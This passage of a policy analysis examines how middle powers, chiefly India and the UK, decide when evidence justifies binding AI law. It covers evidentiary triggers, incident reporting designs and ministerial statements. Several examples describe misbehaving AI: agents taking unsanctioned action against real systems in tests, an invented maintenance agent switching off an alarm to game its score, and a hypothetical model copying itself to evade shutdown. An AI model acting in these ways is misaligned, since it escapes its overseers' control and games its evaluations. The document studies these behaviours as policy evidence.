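# How middle powers decide that evidence warrants binding AI law

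## What counts as evidence for an AI law, and why middle powers face the question differently

Governments can deal with artificial intelligence (AI) through guidance, which companies may ignore, or through binding law. India, the United Kingdom, Singapore, Brazil, Canada, South Korea, Japan and Australia have all faced this choice. Most began with guidance and said they would legislate when the evidence called for it. Guidance still predominates. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the rules on general-purpose AI (models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind chatbots) in twenty jurisdictions, including these eight. At the end of July 2026, only 22 per cent of the provisions it found were in binding law.

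Ministers seldom specify what evidence would justify a binding AI law. Singapore's government, for example, had published a voluntary framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. On 6 May 2026 Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what triggers would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) replied in writing that the uses of agents, and the safeguards for them, "are still evolving". It said it would watch how each sector deploys agents, consult, learn from practice abroad and adjust the framework as necessary. It named no trigger. Ministers later described a three-part test but set no thresholds for it.

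### How to take a trigger apart

An evidentiary trigger is a finding or event that a government has said, or shown, will move it from voluntary guidance to binding law. It has four parts. The signal is the observation itself, such as an incident report or a test result. The threshold is the level at which the signal should lead to action. The third part is a person or body that decides whether the signal has reached the threshold, and the fourth is the legal consequence if it has. In drink-driving law, the signal is a breath test result, the threshold is the alcohol limit, a court decides whether the driver exceeded it, and the consequence is the loss of a licence.

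MDDI's answer has about half of this. The ministry named a loose signal (how sectors use agents) and said that it and the sector regulators would be watching. It did not say how much trouble would be too much, and it promised only an adjusted framework, presumably as voluntary as the old one. If an agent emptied the accounts of a thousand bank customers in Singapore, Lim could not tell from the answer whether a law was due.

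The European Union's AI Act contains a much fuller specification. Its signal is the amount of computation used to train a model, and its threshold is 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion), above which the law presumes that the model carries systemic risk. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them adversarially, by trying to make them misbehave. They must also report serious incidents, and they face fines if they fail to.

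That threshold applies within an existing law and determines which companies have which duties. Lim's question, whether to have the law at all, comes before that. The two are easy to confuse because politicians talk about thresholds in both cases. A standby power falls between them, since parliament grants it by statute in advance and ministers can activate it later without a new act.

Even rules that governments have already written tend to be incomplete. Schwab and colleagues counted 127 prohibitions on uses, capabilities or outcomes of general-purpose AI, and none sets a capability level at which it takes effect. More than half don't specify who would detect a breach. Of 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, 19 set no consequence for failing to report. These figures describe rules, many of them voluntary, and don't directly measure how governments decide to legislate. Still, officials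 who leave the threshold out of a finished rule probably had no precise threshold for deciding to write it.

### Five kinds of trigger

Governments have used or proposed about five kinds of triggers for AI law. The examples below of a capability and a scandal are invented.

- Accumulated harm: the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and a government concludes that the total has grown too large.
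- A gap in existing law: an AI model fails badly at a bank, but without a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, so no existing duty to report the failure applies.
- A demonstrated capability: in a test before release, a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological weapon.
- A proxy such as training compute: a developer uses 10²⁶ operations to train a model, a figure that forms one of the conditions in South Korea's decree.
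- A single public scandal: a newspaper reports that pupils have used an app to make sexual images of their classmates, and a minister promises a bill within the week.

Accumulated harm is the easiest of these to defend in parliament, but it is the slowest to gather, because people have to suffer first and somebody has to record it. The count is also hard to interpret, since a rise from 233 to 362 could mean that AI has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that more journalists write about it. Schwab and colleagues, who cite the figures, treat them only as a sign of a rising pattern.

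Identifying a gap in the law takes legal analysis, whereas the other kinds of evidence come from observation. Several governments hold that a new law is justified only where existing laws are shown to be inadequate, a rule one can call the gap test. The test puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the law. Lawyers can in principle find a gap before anyone gets hurt, but gaps mostly come to light when a real case turns out not to be covered. The bank example shows why they are easy to miss. Schwab and colleagues found that India, Israel and South Korea route AI incidents largely through older reporting channels, such as those for cyberattacks or financial crime. These channels tend to keep their original reporting triggers, though Israel and India have each adapted one to mention AI. Where a channel has not been adapted, an official who sees no AI reports in it may conclude that there is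 no problem.

Capability tests can give warning before any harm occurs, but they require access to the model and agreement on what result would be bad enough to justify action. Few governments have specified such a result. Most of the 136 provisions on evaluation in the same dataset name a type of test without saying what counts as failing. A training compute threshold avoids both difficulties, since a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins and anyone can compare that figure with the threshold. But compute measures what went into a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A developer that learns to get the same ability from less compute can fall below the threshold.

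A scandal can move a legislature faster than any of these other kinds of evidence. It also tends to limit the law that follows to the subject of the scandal, such as sexual images. In practice the kinds mix. For example, a scandal often gets its political force from the discovery of a gap in existing law.

### Triggers stated in advance and triggers visible afterwards

If a government states its trigger in advance, outsiders can check whether the signal has arrived and complain if nothing happens. That is a good reason to want such statements, and also a good reason for ministers to avoid them. A stated trigger costs them discretion, and a number that looks sensible when a minister announces it may look foolish a year later. MDDI's remark that agents and their safeguards are still evolving is a fair summary of the case for saying little. (Whether governments should wait for evidence at all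 is a dispute of its own.)

People can mistake a statement of principle for a trigger. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The principle does not specify what observation would show that humans were losing control, how much loss would be too much, or what British law would then require.

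Researchers can identify other triggers only after a government has acted, by inferring them from the order of events. This inference is shaky because almost every law follows an election, a lobbying campaign, a dispute with a trading partner and more than one incident. It is stronger if the minister who introduces the bill cites the event, and stronger still if the bill's contents match it. A law against sexual deepfakes passed soon after a deepfake scandal is decent evidence that the scandal prompted it, and much better evidence than a general AI act passed after the same scandal would be. Researchers should also look for countries that had a similar scandal and passed nothing.

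The rules written so far suggest that governments respond more to visible harm than to test results. Of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, 90 concern how someone uses a system, 13 concern a harmful outcome and only 24 concern what a system can do. A regulator can test for a capability before release, but it can punish a use only after it has happened. The pattern could also arise because legislatures find it easier to extend an existing criminal law than to write a new kind of rule. The two explanations are hard to separate on this evidence.

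### What sets a middle power apart

The term "middle power" comes from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on a definition. Some define it by wealth and military strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international bodies or how a country describes itself. Writers on AI also differ on which countries it covers. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (AI Frontiers) uses it for advanced economies that are keeping their options on AI open, including Japan, India, Canada and much of Europe. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) extends it to "major, small and non-great powers", which includes almost every country except the United States and China.

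Schwab and colleagues drop wealth as a criterion. They define middle powers as countries that host no developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) but have a large enough market, or enough regional influence or regulatory activity, to affect how companies deploy those models. This definition is more useful for questions about evidence, because a country's wealth is a poor guide to what its officials can see or do. Japan ranks third of the twenty on a composite score of national weight and South Korea fourth, yet South Korea has binding duties on developers while Japan has no binding provision on general-purpose AI. All eight countries fit a slightly looser definition of a middle power as a state with real regulatory weight that hosts few or none of the companies building the most capable models.

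India and the United Kingdom fit even this version imperfectly. India hosts no frontier developer, but it has more than 1.4 billion people, and a company would be reluctant to leave a market that large. Its income per head is also low for a group of advanced economies. The UK has a frontier developer, Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has a parent company in California. The UK has also taken a more active role. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, described a clause that ministers tabled in October 2026 to let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Yet Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks that even a British campaign for global guardrails, led from the presidency of the G20, needs the support of the United States and China.

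The United States and China control about ninety per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI and produced all fifty of the top-ranked foundation models, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), a study of export controls and national AI capability. Other states mostly rent access, so the earliest signals, which appear while a company trains a model or uses it internally, arise under another country's law. A middle power learns of them if the company chooses to share them. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, can test only the advanced models that companies submit.

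Even that access depends on a third party. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) recounts how the American company Anthropic extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, in June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions, but a foreign government that relied on such access for its evidence could lose it suddenly, through no act of its own.

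Middle powers also lack leverage, and a signal is of limited use to a government that is afraid to act on it. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*, reported on 7 December that the British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had told the BBC that a UK law could cut the country off from the newest models. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, in *Will Canada govern AI for the public good*, also sees pressure from trade complaints that treat regulatory standards as barriers, with Canada, the EU and Brazil among the main targets.

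The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media* (November 2026) is more optimistic. It argues that smaller democracies are steadily building the leverage to set their own terms, because they can place conditions on companies that want to operate within their borders. Much depends on what compliance costs. When the EU passed its data protection law, many firms rebuilt their systems for everybody because one system was cheaper than two. Schwab and colleagues cite Christoph (2026) for the argument that an AI company can instead keep its model identical everywhere and write extra paperwork for the strict market. They also cite a counterargument from Iradukunda (2025) that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that adopts them for Europe in effect adopts them worldwide. Both arguments concern a market of some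 450 million people, and Singapore, with about six million, cannot count on the second argument holding for its own rules.

### Alignment failure, misuse and malfunction

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system pursues something its developers or users did not intend. In misuse, the system does what a person asks, and the person is at fault. In an ordinary malfunction, the system pursues the intended task but does it badly.

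*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes two examples of recent harms that illustrate the contrast. Fraudsters used AI to help carry out a $25.6 million scam, which is misuse. A system accidentally deleted all of a company's code, which, as described, is a malfunction. The best recent candidates for alignment failure come from accounts that the UK's institute and two frontier developers published in July 2026. These accounts describe AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

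Whether all nineteen were alignment failures depends on why the agents acted as they did. Suppose an agent attacks a live server. If it believed the server was part of the exercise, it made a mistake. If it had the information that the server was real and off limits, but attacked anyway because that was the quickest way to finish the task, it was pursuing the task in a way nobody intended, which is an alignment failure. The damage may be identical, so an investigator needs the agent's logs, and often further tests of the same model, to tell the two cases apart. For most models, the developer controls access to both the logs and the model.

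The standard official vocabulary sorts events differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has defined both "AI incident" and "AI hazard", and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) reproduce the definitions in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm of one of these types:

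- injury or harm to the health of a person or group;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead" to an incident. Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, so their definition would give a higher total than the OECD's for the same year and country. Neither definition depends on what goal the system was pursuing. Under the OECD's wording, the scam and the deleted code both qualify as incidents, while an agent that deliberately attacks a live server but does no damage has produced at most a hazard.

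## India: from "no separate law needed" to drafting one

India's government reversed its position on AI law in about seven months. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published guidelines that found no need for a separate act. By June 2026 the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted one, and in October he said the risks had crossed a threshold. The guidelines contain no such threshold, so outsiders had nothing to check his claim against.

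Vaishnaw's earlier conditions for a law were mostly political. In July 2024 he told reporters that regulation would take a political consensus, and that all sections of society must first understand AI's threats and potential. "Only then we should approach legal action," he said, according to Outlook India. By September 2025 he was talking about safety, saying that the government would soon publish a governance framework and could over time turn the parts needed for citizens' safety into law and leave the rest as a framework, according to The Week's *India's AI safety push* (2025).

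### The test in the guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) came out on 5 November 2025, after about two years of committee work. A first draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. MeitY then appointed a new drafting committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras. The committee reviewed existing Indian law and concluded that it could deal with many of the risks. For example, the Information Technology Act of 2000 and the criminal code already cover impersonation with a deepfake, a realistic fake made with AI. The committee therefore wrote that "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at this stage, "given the current assessment of risks".

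It also described when that answer might change:

- New "rights or obligations" may follow if existing regulations are "unable to tackle the emerging risks to individuals".
- Regulators may make some voluntary measures mandatory "as the industry matures".
- In the medium term, the government should amend laws, "as may be needed, to address regulatory gaps".
- In the long term, it should adopt new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities".

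The committee did not say how badly existing rules must fail before they count as unable to cope, how to recognise a mature industry, or what dates it meant by "medium term" and "long term". It proposed an AI Governance Group of ministries and regulators, chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser, to study emerging risks and gaps in the law, but did not set a level of risk at which the group should recommend an act. The first two conditions describe only what "may" happen, so a government could accept that either one holds and still do nothing.

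In the guidelines, the committee called for an Indian risk framework "based on empirical evidence of harm" and advised regulators to prioritise "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being. This favours evidence of accumulated harm over capability tests. But the committee also named loss of control over AI systems as one of six categories of risk, and warned that advanced systems may create "covert protocols" to work with each other. Such a risk could become serious well before it produced any empirical evidence of harm in India.

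The committee did apply the gap test to some statutes. One Indian law forbids medical staff to reveal the sex of a foetus, because parents have used the information for sex-selective abortion. The committee wanted that law reviewed because an AI model that reads scans could be misused to the same end. It also saw a gap in the Information Technology Act and wanted it amended. The Act gives "intermediaries" immunity for content that other people post. The Act defines them broadly enough to include cyber cafes, but an intermediary loses its immunity if it modifies the content, and many AI systems generate content themselves.

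That question was still open the following summer, when Manish Tewari, a member of parliament, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries. The junior minister Jitin Prasada replied that it depends on the service and on what the AI system does. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), a column for privacy professionals, recounts the exchange.

The review of copyright law has been slow too. A government committee finished its first working paper on AI and copyright in December 2025 and said the second would follow in two months. It had not prepared the second by October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, in July 2026, the Delhi High Court found at a preliminary stage that the fair-dealing exception covers OpenAI's storage of a news agency's work for training, as Nadkarni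 notes. The guidelines had suggested that the exception might not extend that far. Such judgments complicate the gap test, because they can shrink or widen a gap while officials are still looking for it.

### How the incident database would work

The committee wanted its evidence of harm to come mainly from a national database of AI incidents. To illustrate the design, suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to run its maintenance, managers score the agent on how few alarms go off, and the agent switches off an alarm.

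Under the guidelines, the company, a public body, a regulator or an individual could report this, but none would have to. The committee wanted protocols to keep reports confidential and wanted people to be able to report without the threat of penalties. It also asked every organisation that deploys AI to run its own grievance system for customer complaints, separate from the database.

The committee defined "incident" in two ways, and the silenced alarm counts under only one of them. The chapter on incident reporting uses the OECD's definition, which requires actual harm, so an alarm that nobody happened to need would not qualify. The glossary defines an incident as an event in which a system "malfunctions, produces unintended outcomes, or behaves unpredictably, potentially causing harm", which covers the silenced alarm and would cover many alignment failures. If officials build the database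 on the OECD's definition, they will leave these cases out and get a quite different picture of how AI is behaving in Indian companies than the glossary's definition would give them.

The report would go first to a local database run by a sector regulator or another authorised body. The local databases would record cases in the same format so that a central system could query them and combine the results. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, already receives reports of cyber incidents. The committee proposed using such existing channels to monitor vulnerabilities in AI systems across critical sectors and to help develop tools that detect threats. It also wanted the databases to hold classified intelligence on AI-enabled attacks and disinformation. It did not assign CERT-In or any other agency to run the whole system.

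Analysts would then look for trends and pass them to policymakers. Law enforcement agencies might also work with the AI Safety Institute to turn the reports into risk frameworks for telecoms, power grids and nuclear plants. The government had recently set up the institute to test AI systems and advise on safety. No set number or severity of reports would oblige anyone to propose a law.

Ravindran had co-written a stricter proposal a month earlier. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper from IIT Madras's Centre for Responsible AI, argues for an independent ombudsman because India has no enforcement agency for AI incidents comparable to CERT-In. Developers and deployers of high-risk public systems would have to report incidents, as would organisations that use AI in their daily operations. Citizens could also report incidents, and software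 would collect further cases from news articles, legal documents and foreign databases.

Each case would pass through six stages: identification, reporting, assessment, publication and notification, response, and resolution. The ombudsman would set deadlines for these stages, and its protocols would require staff to verify the facts, preserve evidence, anonymise the data and limit who can see it. Depending on the incident's severity, a sector regulator could fine those responsible or take the system out of service. In the invented case, the electricity company would probably have to report the alarm, and a regulator could take its agent out of service.

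Raju and Ravindran also use broader definitions. They define hazards separately from incidents, and they count "unforeseen behaviour" and "surreptitious behaviour" among the harms that make something an incident. On a literal reading, an agent that hid its actions would qualify even if nothing else went wrong. The wording is loose enough that an ombudsman might be overwhelmed by trivial reports, but it comes closer to describing an alignment failure than anything in the OECD's definition.

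The two designs differ mainly on whether reporting is compulsory. Voluntary reporting without penalties encourages honesty among companies already inclined to it, but a company that could lose customers or be sued has good reason to keep quiet. Compulsory reporting deals with that problem but needs legal force, so Raju and Ravindran ask regulators to develop a legislative framework that makes AI providers disclose risks and incidents. This leaves India with a circular problem, because the government wanted evidence of harm before it passed a law, but the system most likely to produce that evidence needs a law to operate.

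Neither version was probably operating by early December 2026. The committee's action plan scheduled the groundwork for a database for the short term and its operation for the medium term. Nadkarni, surveying India's AI institutions in August 2026, describes a coordination group, an expert committee, the AI Safety Institute and thirteen government-backed projects on responsible AI, but no incident database. Schwab and colleagues, whose mapping runs to July 2026, show Indian AI incidents going largely through older reporting channels. A pilot could have existed somewhere in the government, but ministers are unlikely to have had a working national database to consult when they changed their minds.

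### Binding rules for deepfakes

India already had binding rules for one kind of AI harm by then. In October 2025 Vaishnaw told a conference that regulations on deepfakes would come "very soon", though he added that AI "cannot be regulated simply by passing a law" and also needs a technical solution (NDTV, 2025). In February 2026 the government amended its rules under the Information Technology Act. Among other duties, online platforms must now remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it (The New Indian Express, *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus*, 2026). In the spring MeitY consulted, with a deadline of 7 May, on further amendments that would require clear labels on AI-generated content (Nair, *India Pushes AI Content Rule Deadline, Boosts Digital Oversight*).

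The government moved faster on deepfakes than its own committee had advised. The committee had called them "a growing menace", but it wanted a panel of experts to develop standards and the new AI Governance Group to review the legal framework. The government formed its version of that group only in April, two months after it changed the rules. It could act quickly because it needed no new act of parliament and because the harm was already familiar to the public and the courts.

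Deepfake cases kept reaching the courts afterwards. On 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down deepfakes that falsely tied a cabinet minister, Nitin Gadkari, and his family to wrongdoing over an ethanol programme. The judges also asked why platforms had no effective way to deal with clearly abusive material without making victims go to court, as Nadkarni recounts. The three-hour limit does little to address that complaint, since it starts only when a court or an authority steps in, and a schoolteacher in a small town probably can't get a court's attention within days as a cabinet minister can.

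### The turn towards a law

In December 2025 the government was still defending the position in the guidelines. *India not planning separate AI law; Digital India Act remains stalled* (Singh, 2025) reports that S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, said the government would use data protection and intellectual property law rather than a standalone AI act. On 19 December the government told the upper house of parliament that a single law across sectors was not needed at that stage.

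In April 2026 India set up the coordination group, called the AI Governance and Economic Group, and a committee of experts to support it. In June the minister, Vaishnaw, changed course. He told a news agency that he saw "a requirement for a new law", arguing that AI has little in common with the technology of 2000, when parliament passed the Information Technology Act. exchange4media reported the remark in *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw*.

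Krishnan followed in July, saying that existing laws had dealt with the first challenges of AI but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). On 9 July he went further and said that the government would open discussions with interested groups and begin drafting. Nadkarni reads this as the government testing whether India's technology-neutral laws are sufficient, although the decision to start drafting suggests that officials already doubted they were.

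On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within thirty days. It would form the basis for regulations and cover safety and security, skills, inclusion and limits on harm (Aryan, 2026, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw*). *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that on 23 October he said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law. By then the paper was due "in the coming weeks", with no date.

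The thirty days ended in early November. The paper was still unpublished on 6 December, and MeitY cited developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The newspaper reported the delay in the context of global concerns over AI and encryption.

### Which evidence moved the government

In June, Vaishnaw gave the age of the Information Technology Act as his reason. That is a fair point, but it can't explain the timing. The Act was only a few months younger when the government told parliament that no new law was needed, and the guidelines had also cited the Act's age and asked for amendments.

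In October, Vaishnaw dwelt most on deepfakes. The New Indian Express quotes him calling them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and saying that they are getting harder for people to recognise. There is plenty of evidence about deepfakes, but it too explains the timing poorly. The committee knew about them in 2025 and thought existing law could deal with them, and the government had since tightened the rules. Deepfakes could justify another amendment more easily than a general act. Vaishnaw also named user harm, psychological disorders and cybersecurity as concerns.

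Cybersecurity fits better. In early June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. On 5 June its deputy governor, Swaminathan Janakiraman, confirmed that both the bank and a forum of regulators were concerned with models of the class of Anthropic's Mythos. Nadkarni (2026) describes these steps in an earlier edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. Vaishnaw's call for a new law came within days of them. The Reserve Bank imposed the duty in response to a capability that a foreign company had demonstrated abroad, without waiting for Indian banks to lose money.

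It is less clear whether the same evidence moved Vaishnaw. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) points out that he did not say what prompted the change, and it may have had other causes. The government has planned for some time to replace or overhaul the Information Technology Act, and Nadkarni suggests that the AI provisions might become part of that project. In that case, the government may simply have found a new purpose for a stalled bill.

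Loss of control is the hardest of the possible motives to establish. Andhrajyothy's *ఏఐ నియంత్రణకు చట్టం?* (2026), a Telugu-language newspaper report whose headline means roughly "A law to control AI?", presented the October announcement in the context of worldwide concern that AI models were breaking the controls placed on them and acting covertly, but that framing was the newspaper's. According to EconoTimes, Vaishnaw said on 23 October that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. However, this is a general principle that he could have stated in any year since 2023.

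No official in these accounts cited a report from a national incident database. The figures in circulation came from other sources. Nadkarni, for instance, quotes IBM, which classed 26 per cent of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated. A commercial survey may be roughly right, but IBM chose the question and the categories, and a ministry can't go back to the cases to find out what the AI system did. Of the four parts of a trigger, the October announcement has a person who decides (the minister), a consequence (a consultation, then presumably a bill) and several possible signals, but no stated threshold.

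### Waiting and its critics

The best argument for the original policy is that India had plenty of law but little capacity to enforce it. The guidelines mention limits on regulatory capacity and the lack of a lead regulator for new technologies. A new act would have given the same few officials more to do. Sector regulators know their industries, and the Reserve Bank's action in June suggests that they can respond to a new capability within weeks. The committee also feared that heavy compliance duties would slow the spread of AI in farming, health care and education, where it expected large benefits. It argued that voluntary measures could "provide the evidence base for binding rules", which implies that waiting would lead to a better law.

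That last argument works only if somebody collects the evidence in the meantime. A year after the guidelines, the database had apparently not started, and Raju and Ravindran had warned that the lack of standard definitions was already making incident reporting in India unclear and inefficient. Relying on sector regulators also has limits. The Reserve Bank can give orders to banks, but a hospital or power company that uses the same model answers to a different regulator, which may not have noticed the problem. And under existing laws, the victim of a deepfake may have to go to court to get it removed, which the Bombay judges questioned.

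Some of the reasons for waiting will still apply after a new law. Vaishnaw has said throughout that law alone cannot regulate AI. He favours what he calls a techno-legal approach, in which engineers build legal requirements into the systems, and he wants industry to take the "primary responsibility" for the risks. On 23 October he also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. India could pass an act and still depend on foreign companies and governments to find out what the most capable models do.

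In October officials treated rising risk as a reason to legislate, but in December they cited developments in advanced models as a reason for delaying the consultation paper. A one-month delay is short by the standards of legislation, and revising the draft before publication was sensible if models had changed enough since October to make it out of date. But without a stated threshold, officials can use the same kind of news to justify either legislating or delaying, and more of it will probably arrive before the paper is published.

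## United Kingdom: conditions stated in 2024 and the push for law in 2026

In February 2024 the British government set out fairly detailed conditions for an AI law, unlike India, whose minister said that the risks of AI had crossed a threshold that nobody had written down. By early December 2026 British ministers had accepted much of the evidence those conditions call for, and the prime minister was warning of a "dangerous tipping point", but there was still no AI bill. The closest measure was a clause on AI companies that ministers had tabled for a cyber security bill.

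### The conditions of February 2024

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out the conditions in *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) presented to Parliament on 6 February 2024. The document followed a consultation on a March 2023 white paper, in which ministers asked existing regulators to apply five broad principles, such as safety and fairness, in their own fields.

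DSIT kept that approach for most AI, because the risk depends mainly on where and how people use a system. It made an exception for "highly capable general-purpose" models, roughly what others call frontier models. A flaw in one such model can cause harm in many industries at once, and no single regulator is responsible for it. DSIT illustrated the problem with a fictional accountancy firm that buys a recruitment tool. The tool discriminates because its maker built it on a foreign company's model trained on biased employment records. Equality law tends to hold the accountants liable, although they know the least about the model and are the least able to fix it.

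The government said it would consider legislating for the developers of these models only if it had concluded that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate;
- it had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way;
- it could not be confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
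- binding measures would reduce the risks significantly "without unduly dampening innovation and competition".

This test is stricter than the gap test, which requires only that existing law be inadequate. Two of its conditions concern the remedy, so proof of danger alone can't satisfy it. Suppose a new model copies itself to outside servers whenever its operators try to shut it down. Officials could agree that the safeguards had failed, the company had broken its promises and no existing law applied, but still decline to legislate because they doubted that a British law would help.

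The government would also decide for itself whether each condition had been met. It phrased the conditions in terms of what "we determined" and "we assessed", and in the summary it promised to legislate "when we are confident that it is the right thing to do". It set no risk threshold or deadline and gave no outside body a role. Critics could argue that the conditions had been met, but they could not show that ministers had broken a commitment.

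DSIT wanted any future law to apply only to the few developers of the most powerful models. It suggested identifying them by thresholds that combined training compute and capability tests, which officials would update as the technology advanced. DSIT left open when to introduce such a law. It listed "When should the government and regulators intervene?" among the questions it still had to work out, and promised expert discussion papers.

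DSIT expected the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) to give the government early warning of some of the worst risks. When the institute found a dangerous capability, it would talk to the developer about safeguards and work with the government's existing risk managers and regulators. DSIT did not explain how such a finding would lead to a bill.

DSIT argued for waiting because early rules might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or deprive people of useful technology. But it expected legislation eventually, writing that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". It also came close to conceding that one of its conditions for legislating was already met on the day it published them. It said that developers of the most capable models "currently face the least clear legal responsibilities", and that existing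 regulation covered their systems least, even though those systems presented some of the greatest potential risk.

DSIT was more hopeful about voluntary measures. Seven frontier companies had published their safety policies at the government's request ahead of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. But DSIT warned that commercial incentives might not always match the public good, and that voluntary rules would become much harder to manage if more firms learned to build highly capable systems.

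### A promise without a bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 general election promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and attached no conditions about evidence. Labour won, but the King's Speech of May 2026, in which the government announced its bills for the new session, contained no AI bill. In late September, Heaton (2026) wrote in *Parliament says UK AI rules are not fit for purpose* that the government had said since 2024 that it intended to legislate but had introduced nothing.

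Labour had decided before it took office that the most powerful models needed a law, so a lack of evidence is unlikely to explain the delay. It then lacked agreement on what the law should contain, the will to spend parliamentary time on it, or confidence that it would work.

The government did act on harms that the public could see. The minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, has claimed credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for announcing a social media ban for under-16s. Both fit the pattern in which a visible harm leads to a rule about that harm.

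### September 2026: calls for a shutdown power, a regulator and a ban

By September 2026, campaigners for an AI law had identified the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill as one they might attach it to. The bill tightens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. It extends those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours and raises fines. As drafted, it regulated organisations that attackers might target. AI developers differ from these organisations because their products might carry out attacks. In early September, ministers resisted bringing developers into the bill.

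Some members of the House of Lords wanted ministers to have emergency powers, which newspapers call a kill switch, to shut down dangerous AI systems. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*, reported the proposal on 7 September, along with the criticism that Britain also needs to depend less on foreign technology. That dependence could affect whether ministers ever used the powers, because switching off a model that ran hospital appointments would also stop the appointments unless the hospitals had a replacement ready. The powers would be held in reserve, and ministers would need to decide in advance what finding should activate them.

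A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights published a broader case for legislation, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel chairs the committee, whose twelve members come from both houses of Parliament and include Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians. The report reviews the protections that apply before and after an organisation deploys an AI system. The members found gaps in the law, unclear liability, a lack of effective remedies and fragmented regulators. Sobel said of AI, "We are unprepared to deal with its consequences." According to Heaton, the members wanted a law with heavier duties for riskier uses, compulsory transparency about how companies build and deploy AI, and a single independent regulator.

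Their report is good evidence that existing legal powers fall short, but weaker evidence for the targeted remedy the 2024 government had in mind. DSIT had wanted to regulate only a few developers, whereas the kind of law the committee wanted would cover a supermarket that screens job applications with AI as well as a company that trains frontier models.

Sobel also sponsored a much narrower and more drastic bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported on 15 September that more than seventy MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, which probably ended the bill's chance of becoming law, since backbenchers' bills seldom pass without government support.

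A ban appeals to people who expect the decisive evidence to arrive too late, because it doesn't depend on that evidence. But it would be hard to enforce. Someone would have to judge, while a company was still training a model, whether the result would be superintelligent, and would need to know what was happening inside a laboratory that is most likely in California. Even so, the number of signatures shows that many legislators no longer accepted that the law should wait until understanding had matured.

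Ministers looked for something narrower. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that they had trouble agreeing on how far the rules should go and which risks to address, while the government was presenting itself as a world leader. If Breese is right, the government was stuck on the second of DSIT's conditions, because ministers who still disagreed about which risks to address had not yet identified a remedy for them.

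### "We will legislate wherever necessary"

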